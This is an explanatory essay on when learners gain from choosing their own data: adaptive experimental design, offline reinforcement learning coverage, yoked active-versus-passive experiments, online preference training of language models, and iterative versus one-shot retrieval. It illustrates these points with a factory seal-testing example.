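1. The program draws a possible truth, such as the positions of two hidden signal sources, from the starting beliefs.
2. The network picks a measurement, the program simulates the result, and the network uses that result to pick the next measurement.
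3. At the end, the program checks how much better the drawn truth explains all the results than other possible truths do.
4. It adjusts the network to increase this difference, then repeats the process with a new truth.

In the real experiment, the network made 30 choices in about 0.05 seconds, while a conventional adaptive method took two and a half hours. Foster and colleagues also compared the network with the best fixed plan they could find. The scores below estimate the total information gained, and a range gives the lower and upper estimates.

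| Unknown quantity | Observations | Simple plan | Optimised fixed plan | DAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of two signal sources | 30 | 8.3 (random) | 8.8–8.9 | 10.9–12.4 |
| How much a person discounts delayed payments | 20 | 1.9 (list written by a researcher) | 2.5 | 5.0–5.1 |
| Rate of infection | 4 | not tested | 2.0 | 2.1 |

For the signal sources, choosing good positions in advance added about 0.5 to the random score, and reacting to results added at least another 2. The signal fades quickly with distance, so most useful readings are close to a source, whose location is unknown beforehand. The network learned to search in a spiral and then take several readings near any strong signal. The payment questions had the form "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?" They resemble the threshold game, because the informative questions are close to the point where the person answering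 has no preference between the two options. DAD doubled the fixed plan's score on these questions. With only four observations of an infection, reacting to results added about 4%.

Adapting did not always help. On the signal sources, the conventional adaptive method scored 8.8 to 9.1, about the same as the fixed plan. Foster and colleagues suggest that it may have updated its estimates too crudely after each result. It also chose each measurement as if it were the last. They illustrate this second weakness with dividing a line into three pieces as evenly as possible. Someone who thinks only about the next cut starts in the middle, which rules out the best cuts, at one third and two thirds.

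All these scores come from simulations in which the assumed model was exactly right. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the methods are only as good as the model's match to reality, and that simpler rules of thumb may be better when nobody can build an accurate model. A network trained on two signal sources may search badly if there are three.

Later work has made the approach easier to use. Rainforth and colleagues describe a 2022 technique that removes the systematic error from estimates of information gain. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites several successors to DAD. One needs only a simulator, not a formula for the probability of each result. Step-DAD does only part of its training beforehand, while ALINE and JADAI train a system both to choose data and to draw conclusions from it.

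A trained policy of this kind is also well suited to giving advice. Staff could run the network on an ordinary laptop, enter each reading, and see where to take the next one.

### Why adaptive averages come out too low

Choosing experiments based on earlier results can bias the estimates. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that when an experimenter favours options that have done well so far, the average result for each option tends to fall below its true value. Their proof also assumes that the results for a rejected option do not affect the choice among the others.

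Suppose the factory tries two new suppliers, E and F, and half of each supplier's seals pass a harsh test. Staff test one seal from each, then test another from whichever supplier did better, choosing E if they tie. If E's first seal passes, E always gets the second test, and its recorded pass rate averages 75%. If E's first seal fails, E gets a second test only if F's seal also failed. Its recorded rate then averages 25% with the second test and stays at zero without it. Over all cases, E's recorded pass rate averages about 44%, although the true rate is 50%.

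The bias arises because an option that starts with lucky results gets more tests, which pull its average back towards the truth. When an option starts with unlucky results, the experimenter loses interest and its average stays low. Any option named in advance therefore comes out too low on average. The option that comes out on top still tends to look better than it is, because it usually got there partly through luck.

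The error can be large in small experiments. Nie and colleagues simulated eight readings divided between two options with true values of 1.0 and 0.75. Single readings typically varied by about 1. Three common adaptive methods produced averages that were 0.25 to 0.29 too low, an error at least as large as the difference between the options.

They tested three corrections:

- **Splitting the data.** The experimenter takes two readings each time, using one to guide the next choice and keeping the other for the final average. This removes the bias but leaves half the readings out of the estimate. In the eight-reading simulations, the average squared error was 8% to 23% higher than with no correction.
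- **Modelling the choices.** The analyst looks for the values that best explain the readings, given the rule that selected them. This removed more than 90% of the bias and cut the squared error by 14% to 24%. The analyst must know the rule, and the experimenter must add some randomness to the choices.
- **Weighting the readings.** As in Beygelzimer and colleagues' method, readings that were unlikely to be selected count for more. This removes the bias as well, but a few readings can dominate the result, and the squared error roughly tripled.

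A system that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule does not need these corrections if its model is right and it has the complete record, because the probability of each result depends on the truth and the test, not on why the test was chosen. Fixed plans avoid the bias altogether because the results never alter the choice of test. The same is true of adaptive plans for linear models with Gaussian noise when the only aim is to reduce uncertainty.

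The risk is greater for people who use the data later. In an example from Nie and colleagues, a drug company runs an adaptive trial to find the best treatment, and other scientists then use its data to estimate how well each treatment works. If a thousand factories pooled the results of tests that agents had chosen, a model that simply averaged them would underrate suppliers whose first few seals happened to fail. The logs would need to record how the agents chose each test as well as its result.

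## What a fixed dataset cannot teach

When the factory tests randomly chosen seals, its sample resembles the seals it will use later. Most records are less representative, because people made them while trying to get a job done. Offline reinforcement learning uses only such a record, with no new trials. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this is useful when patients, students or customers are part of the system, because accurate simulators are hard to build and an algorithm that experiments on real people may do harm before it has learned much. Learning from a log of normal operations avoids that risk.

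### An option that nobody tried

Suppose the factory can coat its seals with either of two greases. It has always used the first, and 70% of those seals last a year. With the second grease, the figure might be 90% or 50%. The factory's records would be the same in either case, because it has never used the second grease.

Any method that uses only those records must therefore give the same advice in both cases. Keeping the first grease loses 20 percentage points if the second is better, and switching loses 20 points if it is worse. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the loss, because the expected losses in the two cases still add up to 20 points, so at least one is 10 or more. Another million records of the first grease wouldn't help. But if staff coated ten seals with the second grease and switched when at least eight lasted, they would choose correctly at least 93% of the time.

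This argument assumes that nothing else distinguishes the two cases. A chemist who knew what the grease contained might be confident that it would work, and so might a system that had read another factory's report. More generally, Steier's (2025) survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* states that if the record lacks something the target policy does, consistent improvement is impossible "without further assumptions".

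### How well a record covers the best policy

Most records contain some examples of good choices, but not many. The standard measure of coverage is the single-policy concentrability coefficient, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls "a key metric". Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it for the best policy as:

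C\* = max_{s,a} d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here *d\*(s, a)* is how often the best policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later steps counting for less, and *μ(s, a)* is how often the same pair appears in the data. If the best policy generated the data, C\* is 1. If a pair makes up 20% of the best policy's steps but only 1% of the data, C\* is at least 20. If the best policy includes a pair that is missing from the data, C\* is infinite.

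In the simplest case, the learner chooses once among several options with payoffs between 0 and 1. With *N* records, its expected loss compared with the best option is at most about √(C\*/N), so keeping the loss below ε takes about C\*/ε² records. If the best option makes up 1% of the records, C\* is 100, and a loss of 0.1 requires about 10,000 records. Only about 100 of those concern the best option, roughly the number needed to estimate its payoff to within 0.1.

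For tasks with several steps, the method that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse needs about:

N ≈ S C\* / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

*S* is the number of situations, and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. These formulas leave out constants and logarithms. Learning takes fewer samples when the records were made almost entirely by the best policy. In the one-step case with C\* of 2 or more, no method can do substantially better on every problem.

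The coefficient compares individual steps, so the record doesn't have to contain a complete example of the best policy. If one shift's log shows a good way to fit seals and another's shows a good way to set the press, a learner may be able to combine them. Jiang and Xie contrast this with a simpler method that evaluates a new policy by reweighting complete histories. If the people who made the record tossed a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, only about one history in a million matches a given new policy from start to finish. Methods that track the situation after each step avoid this problem when the same situations recur.

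Nobody can calculate C\* from the dataset alone, because doing so requires knowing what the best policy does. Assumptions about its size are still common. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) look for policies that earn a high reward within safety limits, and they assume that the learner knows an upper limit on C\*.

A record can also look complete when an important cause is missing from it. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that choices in observational data often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome. If the factory's log omitted which press made each pump, a reader could blame supplier C's seals for faults caused by the press, even though the log would contain plenty of examples of those seals.

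### Avoiding what the record leaves uncertain

An offline learner that picks the option with the best average result can fail badly, because an option with few records may have a high average by luck. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more records, there is a problem on which this method does badly even though the best option makes up more than 90% of the data.

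Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the score of each option according to how uncertain it is. One version subtracts this penalty from the average:

penalty = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

*K* is the number of options, *n* is the number of records for the option in question, and δ is a small accepted chance of error. Suppose a larger record covers three greases, and δ is 5%:

| Grease | Seals recorded | Share that lasted | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
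|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Q | 25 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| R | 3 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

A learner that chooses by the average would select R based on three seals, while a pessimistic learner selects P. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any option that the record covers well. But pessimism adds no information, so if Q really is better than P, a learner restricted to this record will keep using P.

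Exploring agents commonly add a similar amount to the average instead of subtracting it. With the numbers above, R would score highest, at 1.89, so the agent would test it next. Uncertainty about an option is a reason for an offline learner to avoid it and for an exploring agent to try it.

When experts made the record, a learner may not need to look at outcomes. If the experts chose the best option 80% of the time, the most common of 50 recorded choices differs from the best option in fewer than one case in 50,000. This supports the view that existing records can be enough, at least where skilled people have already found a good policy. Copying the most common choice stops working once the best option makes up less than half of the recorded choices.

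### A lock with twenty steps

Coverage can fall very quickly as a task gets longer. For example, suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row. A wrong press disables it until the next attempt, and a display shows the number of correct presses so far.

If people press buttons at random, the lock opens once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. Failed attempts are still informative because the display shows where each one went wrong, but half of them fail at the first press and another quarter at the second. A thousand random attempts typically reveal only about the first eleven presses, and each further press roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. If the record includes all 20 presses from every attempt, C\* is also about a million.

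An agent that sees the display and remembers its failures needs at most 21 attempts. It repeats the presses it already knows, then guesses the next one. If the guess is wrong, the other button must be right, so every failed attempt settles at least one press. The agent therefore fails at most 20 times before the lock opens, and 10 times on average. An adviser could match this if staff followed its advice and reported accurately.

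Gwern's robot arm has the same structure, but Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a lock of this kind to prove something more general. Suppose someone must choose a rule for collecting data before knowing anything about the system, and cannot change it as results arrive. For some tasks, any such rule needs a number of attempts that grows at least as fast as:

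A^min(S − 1, H)

*A* is the number of actions, *S* the number of situations and *H* the number of steps. Choosing actions at random is the best rule for the worst case.

Starting from a good policy may not help either. Suppose the factory already earns 95% of the possible profit, and the remaining 5% lies behind a lock that its policy rarely tries to open. More records of that policy will add little information about the combination. Xiao and colleagues prove that even halving the remaining loss can take exponentially many attempts.

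The difficulty arises only when there are many steps and many situations, because a fixed record can be enough if either number is small. The difficulty also disappears if the learner can start from any situation. If staff could set the lock to any position, they could run 20 tests in one batch, one at each position, and learn the whole combination without waiting for results. The agent's advantage therefore comes from being able to reach the later positions.

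A single record made by someone who knows the combination would also be enough. Xiao and colleagues observe that promising results in offline reinforcement learning almost always use data from a slightly randomised version of a nearly optimal policy, which they call unrealistic. Their criticism is persuasive for a new machine that nobody has mastered, but weaker for jobs such as driving, where competent people produce much of the available data. Because their proof concerns the worst case, measuring the gap in practice takes experiments, including some that train active and passive learners on the same data.

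### When good coverage is not enough

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can fail even when the dataset covers everything any policy could reach and the learner's candidate models include the correct one.

Their construction can be restated as a purchasing problem. A broker offers the factory a new type of seal. The manufacturer makes it in a huge number of batches, and the broker ships only some of them, but the records contain tests from all the batches. A seal can prove durable, which is worth 1, or ordinary, which is worth 0. In batches that the broker never ships, some seals swell, and no record shows what a swollen seal is worth. The factory knows that one of two descriptions is correct:

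| | Description 1 | Description 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of batches the broker ships | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Durable seals in shipped batches | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Swollen seals in other batches | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Durable seals in the whole record | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Swollen seals in the whole record | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Average value of a seal from the broker | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the factory's present seals are worth 3/8 on average, it should reject the offer under the first description and accept it under the second. But the overall results are the same under both descriptions, and the factory doesn't know which batches the broker ships. Only repeated tests of the same batch would help, and these are rare when there are very many batches. Ordering about forty seals from the broker would usually settle the question, because all of them would come from the relevant batches.

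The result depends on the construction having a very large number of situations, partly random outcomes, and a record that includes situations no policy can reach. If outcomes were fully predictable, good coverage and a correct set of models would be enough. A second theorem applies to records produced by real policies, but the amount of data needed may instead grow exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the length of the task.

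The first theorem requires on the order of the cube root of the number of situations in records. For a billion situations, that is about a thousand records, ignoring constants. Many organisations could collect that many. The theorem is more worrying for systems that work from camera images, because exactly the same image almost never appears twice.

Learning methods can also be unstable. A common approach estimates the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation, and repeats the calculation. Jiang and Xie describe an old result that these estimates can grow without limit, even with infinite data and a set of models that includes the correct one. One way to prevent this is to require that the set also contain every revised estimate. Adding models can break that requirement, so a larger neural network doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

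### Exploration needs structure too

Agents do not escape these difficulties merely by being able to act. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask when exploration can be efficient. They define coverability as the best coverage that any dataset could provide, even one designed by someone who knew exactly how the system worked:

C_cov = min_μ max_{π,h,s,a} d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a)

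The maximum is over every policy π under consideration and every step *h*, so this standard is stricter than covering the best policy alone. Xie and colleagues prove that when C_cov is small, an agent can explore efficiently without knowing what the ideal dataset looks like. After *T* attempts, its average loss is at most *H*√(C_cov/T), up to constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes the same condition on revised estimates that offline methods often need.

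For the lock with a display, C_cov is at most 4. At each step the lock is either still working or disabled, and there are two buttons, so a dataset that divides its records equally among those four combinations covers every policy.

Without the display, the agent learns only at the end of an attempt whether all 20 presses were right. Every sequence of presses is then a separate situation, and C_cov rises to about a million. The agent can choose not to repeat a failed combination, but this only halves the average number of attempts, from about a million with random guessing to about half a million.

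An offline learner with one record of the correct combination can open this second lock immediately. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that even when a dataset covering the best policy exists, which can be enough for offline learning, efficient exploration may still be impossible. Existing records can therefore be far more useful than freedom to experiment when success is hard to find and the records already contain an example of it.

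### Repairing a record with a few new trials

Many learners have an existing record and some chance to experiment, and hybrid methods use both. If the lock's display is working, a thousand random attempts would typically reveal the first eleven presses. An agent that started with that record would need at most ten more attempts to find the other nine, while a learner that relied only on records of random attempts would need roughly a million in total.

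Foster and colleagues note a similar benefit in harder problems, where known methods succeed under the coverage and modelling conditions of their first theorem if the learner can run new trials starting from the situations in the record.

But new data must include what the dataset lacks. Another thousand random attempts would include about one more press of the lock, and another year of normal production would include almost no cases of C's seals on the day line. The test of sixty pumps would supply the missing comparison.

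Steier recommends estimating coverage before using a policy learned from old data and, if coverage is poor, holding the policy back until someone can collect more data. A system that did this check and identified the missing observations would already be an adviser.

### Coverage from pretraining

Large language models may have an advantage over the learners in these examples because they start with an enormous record. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when predicting text prepares a model for later training. They measure how often the model gives a response far too little probability compared with the data:

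Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response drawn from the data, π is the response's probability in the data, and π̂ is the probability the model gives it. With *N* = 100, the formula gives the share of responses that the model produces at most one hundredth as often as they appear in the data, so a low score means good coverage.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work, a method in which the model writes *N* answers and a checker selects the best. They also show that learning to predict text improves coverage automatically and that coverage can improve faster than the usual measure of prediction error. On a graph-reasoning task, coverage predicted success over many attempts better than average prediction error did. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that base models could solve many hard problems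 given enough attempts.

However, the theory assumes that the training text, which determines the model's coverage, already covers the task. Chen and colleagues write that there is "little hope" of good coverage otherwise.

A model with good average coverage can also fail on a particular question that matters. Suppose an event occurs in one case in a thousand but is absent from the training data, so the model gives it a probability of zero. Cov_N is then only 0.001, because the model fails only when that event occurs. But it will fail every time someone asks for a response that depends on the event. If one factory in a thousand had fitted C's seals on a newer press, a model could predict factory reports very well and still miss the comparison that the manager needs.

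Even with good coverage, Best-of-N needs a checker that can recognise the right answer. A program can check a formal proof without new data. Checking the claim that C's seals leak on the day line would require a pressure test, unless an existing record settled the question.

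## Experiments that separate choosing data from receiving it

An agent may learn more than a passive learner because it collected better data. In the example of the lock, a passive learner that received the agent's log would also know the combination. A yoked design tests whether choosing helps beyond the data it produces. One learner chooses its observations, and a second, the yoked learner, receives the same ones. If the chooser still learns more, a difference in data cannot be the reason.

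As with the adviser and the agent, two ideal learners that start with the same beliefs and see the same results finish with the same beliefs. Learners that see the same results can finish with different beliefs only if they started with different beliefs or learn imperfectly.

There are three main explanations for such a gap. First, the chooser's data may target its own errors. If the chooser's hypothesis is hard seals and the yoked system's is the old press, tests that vary only hardness will mostly help the chooser. Second, the data may show the situations that the chooser's own decisions lead to. Third, choosing may improve a learner's attention and memory. *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012), a review of research on people, includes better-targeted information and better memory among the possible benefits. A benefit that came only from attention would matter for teaching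 people, but would give little reason to let a machine choose its own data.

### Kittens and people

In the best-known yoked experiment, in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism copied its movements to the other, which could not walk by itself. According to Simply Psychology's *Held and Hein (1963) Kitten Carosel*, the active kittens developed normal visually guided behaviour and the passive ones did not, although both received the same visual stimulation.

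But the two kittens received different information. The active kitten could connect what it saw with its own leg movements, while the passive kitten's leg movements had no effect on what it saw. The experiment therefore shows that moving matters, but it does not show that deciding where to go matters, because a kitten that walked along a route chosen by someone else might also have developed normally.

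Hein's later work also concerned particular kinds of movement. In a progress report, he wrote that kittens cannot learn to reach for what they see until they can guide their walking by sight. He then examined whether all such coordination depends on eye movements. If it does, the passive kittens' difficulty may have little bearing on learners that gather facts.

Experiments can give the same facts to people who choose their data and people who receive it. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who selected examples with people who only received them, including yoked participants who saw the same sequence as a selector. Participants learned whether an antenna picks up channel 1 or channel 2, a task that Dohnke and Russwinkel (2026) have since adapted. Selecting gave an advantage, which MacDonald and Frank (2016) later replicated, but its size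 depended on the kind of rule that separated the channels. *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (2010), an earlier paper by Markant and Gureckis, had already contrasted simple rules with rules that combine several features.

Markant and Gureckis argue that people choose examples that test their own current hypothesis, and that these are less useful to an onlooker with a different one. Someone who thinks that size determines the channel will try antennas of different sizes, which doesn't help an onlooker who thinks the angle does. Markant and Gureckis used models of how people test hypotheses to show that this effect alone can make selecting examples better than watching another person select them. The experiment does not rule out that closer attention also contributes, but attention should help with every kind of rule, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

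### Two networks learning from the same games

Neural networks make a cleaner test, because a network processes each batch of data in the same way whoever collected it. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on 57 Atari games. Each network estimated the value of every possible action and normally chose the one with the highest estimate, but only the active network's choices controlled the game during training. The passive network had the same design but different random starting weights, and it learned from the same batches in the same order.

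The passive networks generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for their active partners. After 100 million steps, the two networks in a pair would have chosen different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

For example, a system that learns from an experienced press operator's log has to guess what the highest pressure setting does, because the operator hardly ever uses it. If the system overestimates how well the setting works, nothing in the log corrects it, and it will choose the setting as soon as it takes control. An active learner with the same mistaken belief would try the setting, see the seals fail and lower its estimate. But a learner that underestimates an option will avoid it, so it has to explore deliberately to correct the error.

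Ostrovski and colleagues changed one part of the experiment at a time to find the cause:

| Change | Effect on the gap between the networks |
|---|---|
| Passive network trains towards the active network's estimates of future reward | Slightly smaller |
| Active network takes more random actions | Substantially smaller, relative to the active network's score |
| Passive network learns from a larger store of past play | Somewhat smaller, though mostly delayed |
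| Passive network makes more updates on the same data | Larger |
| Passive network trains only its final layer and shares the rest | None |
| 10–20% of the passive network's data come from its own play | Substantially smaller |
| 50% of its data come from its own play | None |

Another experiment started with two identical copies of a network that had already learned to play well. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the other kept learning from that play. In all but the easiest games, the second copy's performance soon collapsed, even though its data came from exactly the policy it had started with.

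These results rule out attention as the cause and show that matching the learner's initial behaviour is not enough. The passive copy changed as it learned, but its data still came only from the original policy. The results do not separate the effect of targeting the learner's errors from the effect of matching its current behaviour, because a network that overrates an action will take it, so its own play both reflects what it currently does and corrects the error.

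The failure may be less severe with other training methods. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that learning from any fixed set of data is unstable unless the network is strongly restrained, and pessimism about rarely tried actions is one such restraint. However, the problem also occurs in agents that learn to predict their surroundings as well as estimate the value of actions. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses the same design with such agents, and describes learning from one's own actions as a form of self-correction.

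### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Passive learning can still teach a system how to choose experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a system only to predict an expert's actions during experiments, then let it run its own. In each task, the expert changed five variables in turn to see how each affected the others, then used the results to make one named variable as large as possible.

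Lampinen and colleagues trained their system on data in which variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated because something else influenced both. In the tests, D was either the best variable to change to increase E or a step between that variable and E. The system discovered the connection through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had produced the largest value of E. In the pump example, a system that had read only about factories where the press was harmless could discover by testing that the press was to blame in this one.

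The system also learned to adapt its experiments to a cue. When the cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, the system tested each of those five once and ignored the others, even for combinations of variables that had never appeared in its training data.

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, showed a similar ability. Lampinen and colleagues gave it four examples of experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined a reward. The examples covered only two of these features, but the model could handle the third, though only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Explanations also helped in a separate experiment, in which a system's training data never showed which of three features mattered. The system later followed whichever feature its training explanations had mentioned.

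This evidence weakens Gwern's argument that a system must learn by acting to become good at choosing. It does not show that passive training is as good as active training, because the study did not compare the two on the same data. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more reliable strategies. They used small systems of variables without feedback loops and allowed only a few kinds of experiment. The simulated expert could supply unlimited examples, whereas logs from real factories would contain far fewer, many of them badly planned.

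These systems succeeded where the Atari networks failed, but their training tasks were different. The Atari networks had to estimate the value of actions they rarely saw, while Lampinen and colleagues' system copied an expert's actions. Its experiments were also short, so a small mistake had less time to lead it into unfamiliar situations. Both systems eventually needed to act, since Lampinen and colleagues' system could not identify a new causal connection without running its own tests.

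### Preference training with old and new answers

Preference training allows a similar comparison in language models. In offline training, the model learns from pairs of answers collected and ranked beforehand. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and a judge ranks them.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training without giving the online learner extra human judgements. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters and ranked an existing set of answers. The offline learner trained directly on those rankings. The online learner wrote its own answers, and a smaller model that had learned from the same rankings judged them. Online training still reached a higher peak score on all four datasets.

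They then saved everything that online training had generated. An identical copy of the starting model, trained on this record in the original order, went through the same updates and ended up as the same model, apart from small numerical differences due to hardware. Choosing the data therefore had no effect of its own. But when they shuffled the record, training on the same answers and rankings was little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets.

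The result depended on whether the answers suited the model at the time it learned from them. Neither variety in the data nor attention can explain it. A little shuffling did no harm, so the match does not need to be exact. Better answers alone were not enough, since pairs of answers from the fully trained online model hardly helped the starting model. Pairs that included one of the starting model's own answers worked better.

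However, shuffled data came close to online training on a dataset of chat conversations, and did about as well when the model simply learned to imitate the better answer in each pair. On two of three tasks, the gap narrowed as the models grew. These experiments used small models from before 2024, so they may exaggerate the problem for current models.

Later work found that a model can train on answers from a somewhat outdated copy of itself without losing much performance. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and varied how often they updated the copy. The chat score is the percentage of comparisons won against a reference model.

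| Updates to the copy that writes the answers | Maths problems solved (%) | Chat score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 training steps | 58.9 | Too unstable |
| Every 10 training steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every training step | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Answers from the original model helped, but newer answers helped more. For maths, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. The marks for the maths answers always came from the same reference solutions, so the online learner received no new facts about mathematics, but it did get feedback on which of its current answers were wrong. The chat scores are harder to interpret because the model that judged answers during training favoured long ones, although the final test corrected for length.

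The source of the answers can matter more than their quality. *CroCo* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model on answers from a different model. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points, and many stayed flat or fell slightly. Training the 9-billion-parameter model on its own answers improved results in 10 of 14 settings. The other model's answers had improved the model that wrote them in 11 of 14 settings, so they were not simply bad. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that the models it tested gave their own answers a higher probability than answers from elsewhere in 84% to 97% of comparisons.

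*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) also reports an advantage over ordinary supervised training on the same data. The advantage averaged 1.3 to 5.6 points, depending on the model's size and whether it reasoned before answering.

Models do not always learn better from their own answers. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), a model's own answers helped with maths and coding, but answers from other sources did about 3% better for creative writing and personal recommendations, possibly because a model's own writing lacks variety. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training exposes errors that fixed comparisons can miss, but is still limited by what the model can produce.

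Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain mathematically why newer answers help. Each update brings the model closer to the best policy, so its next answers cover that policy better and the rankings become more informative. If *C* measures how poorly the starting model covers the best policy, the number of rankings needed to bring the error down to ε is about:

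Online: *C* ln(1/ε)    Offline, in the worst case: *C*/ε²

For an error of 0.01, this is about 5*C* online and 10,000*C* offline, ignoring constants. The result assumes accurate rankings, large enough batches and a fairly simple kind of model. Unlike Tang and colleagues' learner, this one receives new judgements in every round, so part of its advantage comes from new information.

Kim and colleagues also designed a way of choosing answers that needs only two rounds. The system works out beforehand which answers would be most informative to compare, instead of relying on whatever the current model writes. Under their assumptions, carefully designed data can therefore replace many rounds of a model learning from its own answers.

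### Moving from records to action

A system can learn a great deal from records before it begins to act, including how to experiment. People may even learn better in this order, because someone who knows nothing about a problem can hardly tell which questions are worth asking. In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank found that people who watched first and then chose did better than those who chose first.

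Problems are most likely when the system starts to rely on its own decisions, because the records show the results of other people's decisions. A system that had learned from thousands of pump factories would still need to see the results of some of its own recommendations, especially where it disagreed with the people who made the records. In the Atari experiments, a small share of self-generated data removed much of the gap, but other tasks could need a very different share. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that the system could learn from these outcomes in occasional batches instead of after every action.

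*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-70B processed its own answers and those of four other models. The version trained only to predict text showed almost no difference, while the version further trained to follow instructions made more confident predictions when reading its own answers. This suggests that the further training makes a model treat its own output differently, but not that the model gets better at finding its own mistakes.

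An adviser can also correct its errors in this way if people act on its advice and report the results. But if they follow only the advice they already agree with, the adviser will mostly see the results of their judgement, and its mistaken beliefs may remain untested.

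## Repeated search compared with a single retrieval

If the case for relying on existing records is right, a single retrieval should answer questions nearly as well as repeated search. Several studies have compared the two.

### A question that needs three searches

Suppose one of the factory's pumps floods a bakery in Harbour Street, and the manager asks who made the rubber in that pump's seal. Answering requires three documents from the factory's archive. The bakery's complaint gives the pump's serial number, 4471. The assembly log shows that pump 4471 has a seal from batch 88, and the delivery note for batch 88 names the rubber manufacturer.

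One-shot retrieval compares the manager's question with every document in the archive. Keyword search ranks documents higher when they share words with the question, especially rare ones. Dense retrieval turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and returns the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. Either method would probably find the complaint, because it mentions the bakery. But the assembly log has an almost identical entry for every pump, and nothing in the question identifies the entry for pump 4471. The other results would probably be complaints about other floods, or general pages about rubber.

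An iterative system reads the complaint, searches for "4471", reads the log entry, and searches for "batch 88". It could not have searched for "4471" at the start, because that serial number appears only in the complaint, which its first search returned. To get the answer in one round, it would have to search for every pump and every batch at once. With 10,000 pumps and 400 batches, that would take 10,401 searches instead of three.

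Some questions need several documents but only one round of search. If the manager asks whether supplier C or supplier D delivered more seals in March, the question names both suppliers, so the system can send both queries together.

In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their written instructions for one of their search agents. Each step is "its own search + fetch, not a bigger query", and the agent gets the next name to search for from the passage it has just read. They also warn the agent against requiring names from two different steps in one query, since no single document is likely to contain both.

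### The same model with one search and with many

Wang and colleagues tested both methods with the same model and the same documents. The model was Tongyi-DeepResearch, which has 30 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions:

- **HotpotQA** has questions that combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- **MuSiQue** also uses Wikipedia, but chains simple questions together so that the steps are more closely connected.
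- **BrowseComp-Plus-Structured** has 830 much harder questions about a varied collection of some 100,000 web pages.

The one-shot system retrieved once and then wrote its answer. The "search-and-visit" agent could take up to 100 steps. For each search, it saw short extracts from up to five pages and chose which pages to open. A third system also searched repeatedly but received the full text of every result. The table gives the best score for each type of system and the average number of tokens per question. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, typically words or parts of words.

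| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus-Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense retrieval | 30.3% (1,000 tokens) | 11.0% (1,000) | 6.9% (2,000) |
| Search-and-visit agent | 43.7% (20,000) | 26.1% (43,000) | 36.5% (58,000) |
| Agent that reads every result in full | 42.4% (72,000) | 20.9% (108,000) | 13.6% (142,000) |

Repeated search helped most on the hardest questions, where it raised accuracy about fivefold. Compared with one retrieval, the search-and-visit agent used roughly 140,000 extra tokens for each extra correct answer on HotpotQA, 190,000 on BrowseComp-Plus-Structured and 280,000 on MuSiQue. These figures understate the computing involved because they count each piece of text once, although the model may process the whole conversation again at every step.

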